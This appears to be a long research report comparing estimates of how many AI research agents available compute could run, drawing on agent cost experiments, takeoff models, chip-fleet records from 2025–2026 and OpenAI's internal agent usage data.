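In an eight-hour run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR uses, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000, according to figures that Milkweed quotes. If the chips had to process from scratch everything the agent read, 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 640,000 such runs. If reading took no computing capacity, the same supply would support 38 million. The actual number is in between, because caching saves most of that processing but still uses some capacity. Epoch AI acknowledged that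 a better estimate for long texts would model OpenAI's total memory bandwidth directly.

### Costs on longer research tasks

Tasks near the limit of a model's ability seem to cost much more per hour of human work than easy ones. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), read the costs off a chart METR published. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the same hourly cost as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour of human work on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability.

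Ord warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older one, so these costs could be several times too high. He also divided each model's spending limit by the length of the task, though most successful runs finish below the limit. The spending limits might explain part of the ninefold rise between 45 minutes and two hours, but a wrong price wouldn't, since it would raise both figures by the same factor.

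Two experiments from 2026 tested agents on longer research. In April Anthropic reported on nine Claude agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. Two human researchers had reached 23% in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including training the models they tested.

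If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours. The agents achieved far more, so they cost at most $161 per human-hour of work. The task suited the agents because it used small models and had a single score that they could check repeatedly.

In July METR (2026) compared agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate includes work on failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time.

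METR then ran six models on the record from March 2026, allowing each run up to $10,000 and five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, a gain equal to 24 hours of human work, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR measures an agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would have achieved as much as the agent for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which pays for 22 hours of human work, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

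At the horizon, the progress a human makes in an hour costs $150, whether a person or an agent does the work. Over the full $10,000, Opus 4.8's cost per human-hour rises to about $420. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the spending, so running the model itself cost about $15 to $45 per human-hour at the horizon and $42 to $125 over the whole run.

These costs can replace the token counts in Epoch AI's calculation. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day cost $190 million. Dividing that by the cost of eight human-hours gives the number of workers, if a dollar uses about the same amount of computing whichever model it is spent on.

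| Work | Cost per human-hour | Eight-hour workers on OpenAI's 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | $1 to $10 | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| METR's software tasks (Milkweed) | $6 | 4 million |
| 45-minute tasks, GPT-5 (Ord) | $13 | 1.8 million |
| Two-hour tasks, GPT-5 (Ord) | $120 | 200,000 |
| NanoGPT up to the horizon, Opus 4.8, without experiments (METR) | $15 to $45 | 530,000 to 1.6 million |
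| NanoGPT, whole run, Opus 4.8, without experiments (METR) | $42 to $125 | 190,000 to 570,000 |
| Training with a weaker teacher, Claude (Anthropic) | At most $161 | At least 150,000 |

Most of the figures for longer work are between 150,000 and 2 million, roughly 4 to 50 times lower than Epoch AI's median. Even the lowest is well above the 10,000 or so people who work at the frontier labs.

Forecasts of research capacity also have to allow for what agents spend on experiments. In METR's runs, only 10% to 30% of the money paid for the model's thinking. That share falls between the 6% of chips that Dean gives to research agents and the half that Aschenbrenner gives them. METR thinks its set-up led the agents to run experiments wastefully, because they had 32 H100s available at all times. The two human contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records combined,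 and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas. Agents that chose experiments as carefully as these contributors did would leave more of the budget for thinking.

METR's results also cast doubt on dividing a supply of tokens by the tokens per human-hour, which assumes that twice as many tokens do twice as much work. In the speedrun, agents found the easier improvements early and then got less improvement per dollar, while the human cost of each 1% improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR suggests that each model can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones again. On this contest, a million copies of Opus 4.8 would therefore do less than a million times the work of one copy.

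Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips could run GPT-5 as 7 million workers on short software tasks. On this task, GPT-5 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so the equivalent number of workers for it is zero.

The size of the expenditure horizon is uncertain because METR had to estimate how long people spend on an improvement. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, less than an hour's pay. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, or 96 hours' pay. METR expects the returns to spending on agents to eventually stop falling faster than the returns to spending on people. The horizon will then no longer exist, and a fixed number of dollars or tokens per human-hour will start to make sense for long research projects.

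## Numbers of AI researchers inside takeoff models

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI improves once AI systems do AI research. Its builders need some figure for how much research those systems do. A few calculate the number of AI workers from the computing available, while others fix it by definition. In two of the newest models, the number has little or no effect on the results because research is limited first by a shortage of chips for experiments or of people to do the tasks that AI can't yet do.

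### Trillions of AGIs in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculated the number of AI researchers for his Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the path from AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it. The model's core is three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). Each combines people, capital and effective compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

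Davidson's best guess is that training an AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. If the training run lasts a year, the count follows in two steps:

1. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the training chips do about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP per second.
2. Dividing by 10^16 gives about 3 trillion AGIs, or nearly 400 for every person alive.

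Davidson's own figure is higher, about 10 trillion, and depends on "some other assumptions". Either a 116-day training run or a fleet three times as large as the one used for training would produce that figure.

Better algorithms don't change the result, because Davidson applies the same efficiency gain to training and to running. If algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient, the training run shrinks to 10^33 actual FLOP and each AGI needs only 10^13 FLOP per second, so the division still gives 3 trillion. The result does depend on the training requirement, which Davidson is very unsure of. He also ran the model with an "aggressive" range of requirements centred on about 10^31 FLOP. If each AGI still needs 10^16 FLOP per second, that gives 32 million AGIs. A requirement of 10^28 FLOP gives 32,000, and Davidson warns that below this level there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

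The running requirement also looks low beside Davidson's GPT-4 estimate. Scaled up from GPT-4 by the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10^36 FLOP would need about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second for each human equivalent, and the compute used in the year-long training run could run 17 billion workers instead of 3 trillion. Davidson's ratio of training compute to running compute is so much higher partly because he took his training requirement from Cotra's biological anchors. Her framework allows for an AI that has to work on a problem for months before it learns anything from the outcome. Training of that kind takes an enormous amount of compute, but it doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished system.

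Davidson used the number, which didn't need to be exact, to argue that computing for running AIs will be abundant, given that only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. A developer could use the extra computing to train a weaker model and let it think for longer. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the training requirement, and runs it on enough computing for 100 billion AGIs. The company might then get the output of 1 billion AGIs. Including this trade-off brings his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

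Even in Davidson's model, extra AGIs eventually stop helping. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* notes that increasing the number of AGIs from 100 billion to 1 trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, because physical equipment becomes scarce. He guessed that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the corresponding limit is the supply of chips for experiments.

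### Running costs that vary by task in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, counts "digital workers" separately for every kind of task. Tasks lie on a scale from 0 (the simplest) to 1 (the most complex). For a task at position i that AI can do, the number of digital workers is:

**N(i) = C(i) ÷ R(i)**

C(i) is the computing assigned to the task and R(i) is the computing that one worker needs for it. The second quantity comes from:

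**R(i) = max(1, T(i) ÷ T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i)**

The last factor is the minimum compute needed to do the task, which rises exponentially with the task's complexity. T is the size of the largest training run so far, and T(i) is the training run size needed for a model to do the task with that minimum. When T is below T(i), the first factor raises the compute needed above the minimum, and m sets how steeply it rises.

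As an invented example, suppose each worker needs at least 10^13 FLOP per second for the simplest task and 10^16 for the most complex, and the company gives each task 10^20 FLOP per second. It can run 10 million workers on the simple task and 10,000 on the complex one. If its largest training run is only a tenth of what the complex task requires, and m is 1, each worker on that task needs ten times as much computing, so the company can run only 1,000. If the penalty exceeds a maximum, the task can't be automated and the number of workers is zero.

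This formalizes the argument behind Greenblatt's figure of 20,000 researchers. A single figure for the AI workforce hides the differences between tasks, since the same chips could run millions of digital workers for writing routine code but only a few thousand for deciding what to research.

GATE gives no count of AI researchers. In the model, a planner divides the economy's effective compute between training and digital workers, and pays for hardware and software research out of total output. Digital workers therefore advance AI by making the economy richer. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it represented how profits from AI pay for more chip factories better than earlier work did, but found it unclear how it handles AIs that become better at research with more training. The model may be acceptable for forecasting growth, but it leaves out AIs doing research directly,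 which matters most for estimating what a laboratory full of AI researchers could do.

### Thirty AIs for every researcher

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) sets the number of AI researchers by definition instead of calculating it. It defines full automation as the point when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person.

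For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 AIs. Together they do as much thinking as 900,000 people working around the clock, or about 3.8 million people working 40 hours a week. On average, they are as capable as the staff they replace.

The "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027* is a similar idea, but its job is narrower. Davidson and Houlden treat it as roughly equivalent to their own threshold, though better at coding and perhaps a little worse at generating ideas. In March 2027, superhuman coders running on the 6% of the leading company's computing that Dean assigns to research agents would be equivalent to 50 top human coders, sped up 30 times, for each member of a staff of 1,000.

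The 30,000 AIs would need very few chips at Dean's rates. He forecasts that each H100e will support about 13 round-the-clock equivalents in early 2027 and 19 at the end of the year.

| | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| H100e needed for 900,000 round-the-clock equivalents | 69,000 | 46,000 |
| The same, in Dean's inference chips | 690 | 460 |
| Share of the leading company's computing | 1% | 0.3% |
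| Equivalents available on the share Dean gives to research | 5.2 million | 19.4 million |

The output Dean expects from each chip is ambitious for early 2027. But if he overestimated it tenfold, the company would still need only about 690,000 H100e, well under half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A definition like this moves the uncertainty from the number of researchers to the date. Greenblatt's budget would pay for 5,000 expert-level AIs at human speed. A company of 1,000 would need 180 times as many to meet the 30-by-30 definition. For the same budget to cover them, the price would have to fall from $3,000 an hour to about $17, which would take about two years at the 13-fold yearly decline that Emberson and Roodman measured. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore date "full automation" two years apart because they define it differently.

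Davidson and Houlden then estimated how much faster software would improve with such a workforce, using surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things the AIs could do, and a simple formula for research output. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. The speedup is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because the AIs have no more chips for experiments than the humans had, and because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

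With a smaller initial workforce, progress would follow the same path more slowly, but the workforce's size doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down along the way. That depends on r, Davidson and Houlden's measure of how much research the AIs gain from each improvement in software compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much an increase in labour speeds up research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

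The workforce also grows during the takeoff, on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden give an example in which software advances by six years' worth of recent AI progress, a millionfold gain in effective compute. Using a rough conversion from Greenblatt, they estimate that the workforce would grow from 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Measured in humans working around the clock, that is a 4,000-fold increase, to 3.6 billion. The rest of the gain makes each AI more capable. They don't expect this to be the typical outcome, and put the chance of at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%.

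### When the number drops out

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, divides AI research into coding and "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff, but the company still has to run the experiments that the system codes. As coding improves, more experiments wait for chips, so further gains in coding add less. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, research taste usually improves quickly enough to drive the acceleration even without better coding or more chips. A company with 10 million AI coders would have little advantage over one with 1 million if both had the same chips for experiments and the same research taste.

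In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. The number of AI researchers disappears entirely. Software improves at the rate:

**[L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

L is the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that AI can do, C the amount of computing and S the efficiency of the software. The three exponents describe the returns to labour, the returns to computing, and how much harder it gets to find improvements. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L ÷ (1 − f) of human labour. Each automated task gets C × S ÷ f of AI labour, but Kwa leaves this out of the formula because he assumes that AI always finishes its part first.

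With 1,000 researchers and 99% of tasks automated, the company makes progress as if it had 100,000 researchers, whether its chips run 1 million AIs or 100 million. Kwa's parameter ranges put α, the exponent on labour, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this hundredfold increase in effective labour speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.6 to 5.

The people remain the bottleneck, however, only if there are enough AIs to do at least as much work on each automated task as the people do on each remaining one. At 99% automation, a company of 1,000 needs AIs equivalent to 99,000 researchers. Greenblatt's 20,000 would be enough only up to about 95%. Beyond that point, the number of AIs would limit research. The 900,000 round-the-clock equivalents in the 30-by-30 definition would be enough up to 99.9%. Kwa's simplification is therefore safe if the high estimates of the AI workforce are roughly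 right, but doubtful if Greenblatt's estimate is.

How much a very large AI workforce can achieve while people still do some of the tasks depends on whether plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. Economists describe this with a number, ρ. At 1, work on one task replaces work on another perfectly. At 0, each task still limits the others, but progress has no fixed ceiling. Below 0 there is a ceiling, and at minus infinity the slowest task sets the pace. Davidson gives a formula for the largest possible gain with unlimited AIs:

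**maximum gain = [1 ÷ (1 − f)]^(1 − 1/ρ)**

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. METR reports that the AI Futures Model uses about −2 for coding tasks, while Kwa's own model allows no substitution at all. Putting these values into Davidson's formula gives:

| Share of tasks automated | Davidson | AI Futures Model | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |

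The choice hardly matters early on, but at 99% automation the highest and lowest ceilings differ by four orders of magnitude, as much as the published counts of AI researchers do. Kwa chose his value to be conservative. It is probably too strict, since a company with unlimited AI labour for some tasks would reorganise its research to rely on those tasks more. But a million-fold gain in research labour while humans still do 1% of the work is also hard to picture, because much of that 1% would be decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

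### Labour and experiment compute

The same question arises between research labour and the chips that run experiments. They are complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can add, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. A common way to write this is:

**research = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × experiments^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Labour and experiments are measured as multiples of their present levels, and a is the weight on labour. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes labour^a × experiments^(1 − a), which both METR and Davidson and Houlden use. METR reports that ρ is −0.15 in the AI Futures Model, which makes the two inputs slight complements.

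The table shows how much research increases when the AI workforce multiplies labour by 90, 900 or 9,000 and the supply of experiments stays the same. The weight on labour is 0.3, within METR's range of 0.12 to 0.35.

| ρ | Labour × 90 | Labour × 900 | Labour × 9,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strong complements) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −0.15 (AI Futures Model) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 11 |
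| 0 (Davidson and Houlden, METR) | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15 | No limit |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 13 | 94 | 850 | No limit |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 28 | 270 | 2,700 | No limit |

The middle column corresponds to the 30-by-30 definition. A forecaster who overestimates the workforce tenfold, giving 9,000 instead of 900, overestimates research by a factor of 1.3 if ρ is −0.15 and by a factor of 2 if ρ is 0. The error makes no difference if the inputs are strong complements, and it carries over in full if they are perfect substitutes. The 5,000-fold gap between Aschenbrenner's headline figure and Greenblatt's could therefore make an enormous or only a modest difference to the speed of AI progress, depending on ρ, which nobody has measured well.

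The case for treating researchers and compute as complements is that ideas about AI eventually have to be tested, and large-scale tests take a lot of compute. Hiring more researchers doesn't let a company skip a training run that needs most of its chips. Experiments already took up most of the agents' spending in METR's NanoGPT speedrun.

Aschenbrenner accepted that experiments would be the main constraint, but replied that AI researchers would use computing at least ten times as well as people do, because they could learn more from small tests, take more care to avoid bugs and run only the experiments most likely to be informative. In the formula, this is equivalent to having ten times as many experiments. With ρ at −0.15 and 900 times the labour, it raises research about sevenfold, while ten times as many researchers would raise it by only 30%. If he is right, the quality of AI researchers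 matters far more than their number, as the AI Futures Model also implies about research taste.

His factor of ten is a guess, though the speedrun offers some support for the idea behind it. The human contributors spent little on chips, which suggests that good researchers can save a lot of computing. But the agents spent freely on experiments, so the speedrun doesn't show that AI researchers will have this skill when they first become numerous.

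Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, gives another reason to expect some substitution: a company with vast amounts of labour could turn to research that needs less computing. The model leaves out this shift, as well as automation in chip production and the wider economy. AI Futures Project reports that, because of these omissions, he raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

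Spending by AI companies doesn't settle whether computing and researchers are substitutes or complements. If they were complements, companies would have moved their budgets towards people as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They haven't, which suggests substitutes. However, models have also grown, so an experiment close to the size of the best models has become more expensive. If computing is measured in such experiments, its price has risen and companies have spent more on it, which suggests complements. The first reading fits research that works on small models, and the second fits research that has to be tested near full scale.

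Kwa argues that the exact value of ρ doesn't matter much in his model, because the ratio of effective labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it covers. The formula supports this, since with 100 times the labour and a weight of 0.3, research rises 4-fold if ρ is 0 and 2.9-fold if it is −0.15. But the 30-by-30 definition increases labour 900-fold at once, and the two values then give increases of 7.7-fold and 4.1-fold. Forecasts of a sudden jump in the AI workforce therefore depend more on the value of ρ than forecasts of gradual automation do.

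The formula also lets us compare Dean's 6% of chips for research agents with Aschenbrenner's half. If ρ is 0, a company does the most research when agents get a share of its research chips equal to the weight on labour, so with a weight of 0.3 the best share is 30%. At that weight, Aschenbrenner's split produces about 20% more research than Dean's. At a weight of 0.12, the bottom of METR's range, Dean's split produces about 35% more than Aschenbrenner's. In both cases, an eightfold difference in the number of AI researchers changes the amount of research by well under a factor of two.

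## Records from 2025 and 2026 against the forecasts

Dean's 6% and Aschenbrenner's half are both forecasts for 2027, but researchers can already check many of the numbers behind them against public data. These data cover how many chips the world and the leading company have, roughly how companies use them, and how much one company's researchers use agents. The chip forecasts have been fairly accurate so far, but OpenAI's researchers seem to run far fewer agents than the company's chips could support.

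### Chips sold and chips running

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Data centres need time to install them, so only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Dean added up the chips produced, so his forecast is better compared with the 20 million sold than with the number running. The gap between 18 and 20 million is small relative to the possible error, since most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

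Dean's forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. He started from 8.5 million H100e and expected the world's stock to double in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled that year, which implies a starting stock of about 7 million. If growth stays this fast, Dean's later figures will be too low. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would rise from 13 million H100e in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, bringing the world's stock to 53 million.

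| | Dean's forecast | Record or projection |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | About 7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million (projected) |
| Leading company, average for 2025 | 1 million | About 900,000 |
| Leading company, average for 2026 | 4 million | 3.2 to 3.8 million (projected) |
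| Leading company's spending on computing, 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leading company's spending on computing, 2026 | $30 billion | $50 billion (planned) |

This section uses OpenAI as the leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over 2025. The projection for 2026 assumes that the fleet triples or quadruples again.

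OpenAI's fleet is easier to estimate than its rivals' because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a chip count using the power each Nvidia model draws and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. The 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million. Neither estimate includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those might add as much as 25%, but OpenAI probably couldn't switch them to research.

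OpenAI had no clear lead. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 615,000. The five labs, including OpenAI, together had about three and a half times OpenAI's fleet. The Anthropic figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI also predicted in the memo that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does, although Anthropic also rents cheaper chips.

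Aschenbrenner's calculation needs 30 million A100-equivalents, or about 9.5 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold twice that many worldwide by the end of 2025. A single company could have 9.5 million H100e by the end of 2027, though that would be a large fleet. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. At the 2025 ratio of chips to power, 12 gigawatts would run 11 million H100e, and newer chips do more computation with the same power.

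Greenblatt's budget is also on course. Tripling $5 billion every year gives $15 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026, slightly less than OpenAI spent in 2025 and plans to spend in 2026. Dean's forecast was about right on chips but too low on spending, because computing cost more than he expected. OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100e-hour in 2025, while Dean's figures imply $1.43. Aschenbrenner's $1 for an A100-hour implies about $3.20 per H100e-hour.

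*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, judged that computing growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run a possible exception, and that progress on all the quantitative measures together ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. Dean forecast that by February 2026 the leading company would finish a training run about four times the size of its predecessor, but AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had yet substantially exceeded the run for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Dean based his estimate of 10 trillion parameters on the size of future training runs. If the runs stay smaller than he expected, the models probably will too, and the same chips will run more copies than he forecast.

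### How companies divide their chips

OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. That leaves roughly 900,000 H100e for all research and development at the end of the year. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess even what share of the parent company's chips the AI lab uses, and its range for Google is one third to two thirds.

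Dean expected customers to take 30% of the leading company's chips in 2025, falling to 13% by the end of 2027 as the company shifted towards its own research. So far they have taken a good deal more than he forecast. Aschenbrenner gave half the fleet to agents and half to experiments, which leaves none for customers. If customers took half the fleet and the company split the rest evenly between agents and experiments, his estimate would fall from 100 million researchers to 50 million.

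Dean may also have underestimated how much computing already goes to experiments. He assigned 4% of OpenAI's chips in 2024 to experiments and 40% to training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch's category is probably broader than Dean's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But Dean limited agents to 6% because he expected a shortage of chips for experiments, and a company that already has many chips for experiments would run short later.

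None of these records shows separately how many chips run research agents, but OpenAI has published a rare record of how quickly chips can move between uses. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number doing it on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips doing reinforcement learning.

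A company that can redirect chips this fast could also raise the share for research agents within weeks, so a low share today is weak evidence about the share in 2027. The episode also matters for regulation, because OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by a restriction will go to other research.

### Agents at OpenAI

The same report describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, based on usage records from January to August 2026. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

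In mid-August, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person on a working day, or roughly one agent running day and night. Averaged over a whole week, it is about three quarters of an agent per person.

Use is very uneven. The median researcher uses $600 worth a day, and one at the 90th percentile uses about 12 times that. Fortune (2026) described a few people who seem comfortable running many agents and a majority who use them sparingly and hesitantly. OpenAI tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and that number is rising.

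The growth has been fast. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, a popular account by the investor Tunguz (2026), reads from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's spending rose from $14 a day in late March to over $600. Its conclusion that this 40-fold rise bought three times the work-hours is misleading, because the 3.1 is a ratio of agent time to human time in August and doesn't measure growth since March. The 3.1 also covers the whole organisation, while the $600 is for the median researcher.

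A fairer comparison starts in June. Until then, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked, so their running time per human workday at least tripled by mid-August. From the same chart, the blogger Willison (2026) put median spending at about $150 a day in June, which implies a roughly fourfold rise. Spending and running time therefore seem to have grown at similar rates over the summer.

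Agents still needed help with longer work. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed intervention. This rate doesn't measure failures, although Tunguz called it a "50% scrap rate". OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long it would have taken a person, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. The 3.1 agent-workdays therefore consist mostly of programming and assistance.

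How much this speeds up research is much less certain. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had many more chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, as the work that is hardest to automate takes up more of people's time.

METR points out that it is very difficult to run an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI, and that most benchmarks of AI research either lack a human score or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In early 2026, AI Futures Project judged that progress was behind this part of its forecast. Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but AI Futures Project thought this implied much less than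 a twofold speed-up in research, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. Since then, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents has risen more than tenfold, so that judgement may be out of date.

### Agents running and agents the chips could run

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many of its chips run research agents. Suppose the research organisation has 2,000 people. This number is a guess, and the results are proportional to it.

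At three quarters of an agent per person, about 1,500 agents are running at any moment. Judging by Li's tests, one GB300 can run about one to four agents on a frontier model, so the 1,500 agents need 400 to 1,500 of these chips, or 1,000 to 4,000 H100e. OpenAI probably had around 4 million H100e by August.

The other approach is to compare spending. The average researcher used at least $940 worth of tokens a day, or $1.9 million a day for 2,000 people. OpenAI planned to spend $137 million a day on computing in 2026, so the agents' share of that spending is at least 1.4% if the tokens cost OpenAI as much as it charges customers.

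| Basis | H100e for research agents | Share of a 4-million fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 1,000 to 4,000 | At most 0.1% |
| Value of tokens at public prices | 55,000 | 1.4% |
| Dean's forecast for 2026 | 160,000 | 4% |
| Aschenbrenner's assumption for 2027 | 2 million | 50% |

The first two rows are far apart mainly because public prices are many times the cost of running the chips. The true share is probably between them and below Dean's 4%. It could be higher if the heaviest users spend far more than $7,000 a day, or if the agents use unreleased models that need more memory than those Li tested.

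If the whole fleet ran agents, it could support between 1 and 6 million of them, while OpenAI's researchers were running about 1,500. The forecasts are about how many agents the chips could run, so OpenAI's low usage doesn't contradict Dean's forecast of 300,000 copies for early 2027, and a further rise in usage wouldn't confirm it. Testing the forecast would require measuring how many agents a given set of chips can run at a given speed, as Li did. OpenAI's data are more useful for showing how many agents people currently find worth running when they have to choose the tasks and correct the mistakes.

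### A research intern on hundreds of thousands of GPUs

When OpenAI first set its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to run the intern, and the full AI researcher planned for March 2028, on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

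On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern by the tasks the system can do and gave no chip count in the announcement.

Altman's figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's usage data. If he meant 200,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, they equal about 500,000 H100e, or an eighth of the company's fleet in August. That is twice the share Dean gives to research agents in 2027. At one to four agents per chip, the chips could run 200,000 to 800,000 agents, or 100 to 400 for each of 2,000 researchers.

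Altman may have included the chips for the agents' experiments in his 200,000. In METR's speedrun, experiments took 70% to 90% of the money. But even a tenth of the 200,000 chips could run 20,000 to 80,000 agents, at least 13 times the estimate from OpenAI's running hours. OpenAI either reached its goal with far fewer chips than Altman expected or has yet to use the system on the scale he described.

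## The estimates in common units and the chip counts they imply

If Altman's "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" come to 500,000 H100e, they could run about 9 million AI researchers at the rate implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast, or about 330 at the rate implied by Greenblatt's. Neither forecaster stated a rate. Each rate here is the number of researchers, in round-the-clock equivalents, divided by the number of chips that run them, in H100e.

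### Converting chips, hours and dollars

An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 does about 989 trillion, so one H100 equals about 3.2 A100s. The 30 million A100-equivalents in Situational Awareness are therefore about 9.5 million H100-equivalents, and the half that runs AI researchers is about 4.7 million.

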